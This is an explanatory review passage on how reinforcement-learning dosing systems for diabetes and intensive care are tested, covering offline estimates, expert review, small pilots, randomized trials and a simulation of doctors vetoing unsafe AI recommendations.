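In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a system called RL-DITR through several of the stages. They developed it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The system consists of a learned model of the patient and a policy trained by interacting with that model. The policy also learns to imitate doctors' doses, which is meant to keep its own doses within a reasonable range.

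The policy had trained on the learned patient model, so good results on that model would have proved little. The researchers therefore compared the policy with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. The researchers repeated the expert review on records from outside the original group and then with the system installed in a hospital.

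They treated 16 patients according to the system's advice only after that. The patients' average daily blood sugar fell from 200 to 155 milligrams per deciliter, and nobody had severe low blood sugar or a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones.

These results justified a larger trial, but they cannot show that the policy was better than a doctor. The trial had no comparison group, and blood sugar often falls when people enter the hospital and start regular insulin treatment. A trial of 16 patients also provides little evidence about safety. Even if 17 percent of such patients would have a severe reaction, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in a group of 16.

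A larger trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to five days of insulin doses set by either an AI-based system or senior specialists. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target range for blood sugar, compared with 73.6 percent in the specialist group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better for the AI group. The system therefore met the researchers' preset standard for being no worse than the specialists, which required ruling out a loss of more than 6 points.

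This trial shows that a randomized comparison of computer-guided doses is practical, at least for patients who are not critically ill and for an outcome that takes only five days to measure. But it should not be counted as a successful randomized trial of reinforcement learning, because the researchers describe the system in their abstract only as AI-based, without explaining how it learned to choose doses. It is also not clearly a follow-up to the RL-DITR trial, since it enrolled its patients in 2021 and 2022, before the RL-DITR results came out.

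### GLUCOSE, a policy still on paper

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, developed a policy called GLUCOSE for a more dangerous setting, the first day in intensive care after heart surgery. GLUCOSE learns the whole range of rewards that might follow a dose, instead of only the average, so it can account for rare bad outcomes.

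The team trained 200 models and chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit under fitted Q evaluation (FQE) on the internal test set of 920 patients. They then reported its result on the same patients, an estimated reward of 0.0 compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. On 649 patients from other hospitals, the estimated reward was −0.63 for the model and −1.02 for the clinicians, so the model's estimated advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39. Differences between the hospitals may explain part of the fall, but selecting the best of 200 models on the test set would also have inflated the first estimate.

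Expert review supported the policy. Two endocrinologists, who specialize in conditions such as diabetes, recommended hourly doses for 20 patients after seeing how each patient's blood sugar later changed. GLUCOSE's doses were closer to theirs than the treating clinicians' doses were. Two other doctors, who did not know where each set of doses came from, rated GLUCOSE's doses at least as safe and effective as those from senior intensive-care specialists.

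The comparison also showed that the policy and the clinicians differed most at blood sugar levels of about 140, near the bottom of the recommended range. At those levels, clinicians in the internal test set gave an average of 5.9 units, while GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. A trial could test that difference directly. So far, the evidence comes entirely from past records and expert opinion, and no patient in the study received a dose because GLUCOSE recommended it.

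A small pilot can reveal problems that no data set contains. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* describes a study of CURATE.AI, which fits a simple curve to each patient's responses and does not use reinforcement learning. Only three patients reached the phase in which they received dosing recommendations. A hospital would want to know about such problems before planning a trial with thousands of patients.

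### What randomized trials in intensive care have found

Computer advice in intensive care has been tested in randomized trials, though mostly with systems other than learned treatment policies. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for trials up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI, and the other five tested other computerized decision support.

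Eight of the ten improved part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two reported fewer deaths. One tested a model that predicts sepsis and the other tested an early-warning system. Both systems alert staff to danger and leave the treatment to them, so neither result shows that a learned policy can choose better doses.

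The gap between eight and two is a reason not to skip the randomized trial. A silent run or a small pilot can show better process measures, but these usually did not lead to clear benefits for patients. Munoz and colleagues also found that trial reports often left out how staff had interacted with the AI, which makes it hard to learn why a system failed.

Advice can also do harm. Festor and colleagues cite a randomized trial of automatic alerts for acute kidney injury that found possible harm in some settings, even though the alerts only told doctors about a condition they would want to treat. A policy that recommends doses can go wrong in more ways. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review, concludes that any treatment recommendation from AI should be tested in a randomized comparison.

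### Can doctors stop bad advice?

Some people would move through these stages faster because a doctor can always refuse the advice. Researchers at Imperial College London, including several of the AI Clinician's developers, tested how reliably doctors refuse unsafe advice.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, brought 38 intensive-care doctors into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers had in fact written the recommendations themselves, four of them safe and two of them dangerous overdoses or underdoses. The doctors were told that the supposed AI had done well on past records but had never been tested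 prospectively.

The doctors said they would have stopped 83 percent of the AI's unsafe recommendations if a machine had been about to give the dose. The figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the dose.

So doctors veto most unsafe recommendations, but a hospital would use such a system often enough that some would still get through. Suppose a policy makes 18 recommendations for each of 1,000 patients, and 1 percent of them are unsafe. At the rates in this experiment, about 30 of the 180 unsafe recommendations would get past the doctors, or about 14 if every request for help led to a rejection. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors, but a junior doctor on a night shift may have to wait for one.

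Doctors can also reject an unsafe dose and still move toward it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the AI's influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Unsafe advice shifted vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice, presumably because the unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had in mind. But the doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to ask for help.

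Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the doctors, showed that these doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. This casts doubt on the hope that explaining a policy's advice can make the policy safe. Colleagues also had an influence, since two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in when the "nurse" argued for the unsafe dose.

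Results on real wards could be better or worse. The doctors in the experiment were under no time pressure, and the researchers acknowledge that the extreme doses they chose may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had reason to stay alert. If a system has been right for months, its rare errors may be harder to catch because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgment. On the other hand, doctors on a ward can examine the patient and correct a dose when blood pressure changes.

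The doctors also vetoed 29 percent of the safe recommendations. A policy that improved on current care would sometimes have to disagree with doctors, and they would be most inclined to refuse those recommendations. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* describes an interview study in which 24 clinicians worked through four sepsis cases with the AI Clinician's advice. Some ignored the advice and others relied on it, so the same policy could lead to quite different treatment depending on who was on duty.

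A clinician's veto is worth having in an early trial, but it is a poor reason to skip expert review and silent mode, which can reveal crude errors without putting a patient at risk.

### Have offline studies replaced trials?

The opposite complaint is that the research never reaches patients. Researchers can download a set of intensive-care records, train a new policy and publish an estimated improvement in months, while a randomized trial takes years and thousands of patients. The complaint is supported by the AI Clinician's slow progress and by the earlier count by Frost and colleagues, in which only three of 50 studies had tested a model in a trial on people. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* says that researchers have used most such models to generate hypotheses, and that bedside use is "still a long way off".

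Zhao writes that most of the literature develops policies on past records, with little evidence about what happens when anyone uses them. But Zhao sees an offline result as an early stage of research, useful for ruling out policies that the records cannot support. On this view, the mistake is to present a high offline estimate as an improvement in care. RL-DITR shows that a group can do the offline work and then go on to try its policy on patients.

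Part of the problem is that researchers benefit from stopping at offline results. If every paper has to promise a benefit to patients, researchers will tend to present an estimate from past records as if it showed one. Zhao suggests that funders support early feasibility work for its own sake, but require later projects to include validation at several hospitals and a protocol for a prospective study. Researchers would also publish the policies they rejected and their reasons, so that other groups don't repeat the failures.

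Zhao also proposes that each study carry an "evidence card" naming the most advanced kind of test it has completed. GLUCOSE would be labeled "external validation" because its developers tested it on records from other hospitals. RL-DITR's 16-patient trial would come closest to "assisted use". The AI Clinician would qualify for "external validation" from 2018, but not for "silent deployment" or any later stage until its developers publish what happened in XP1 and XP2.
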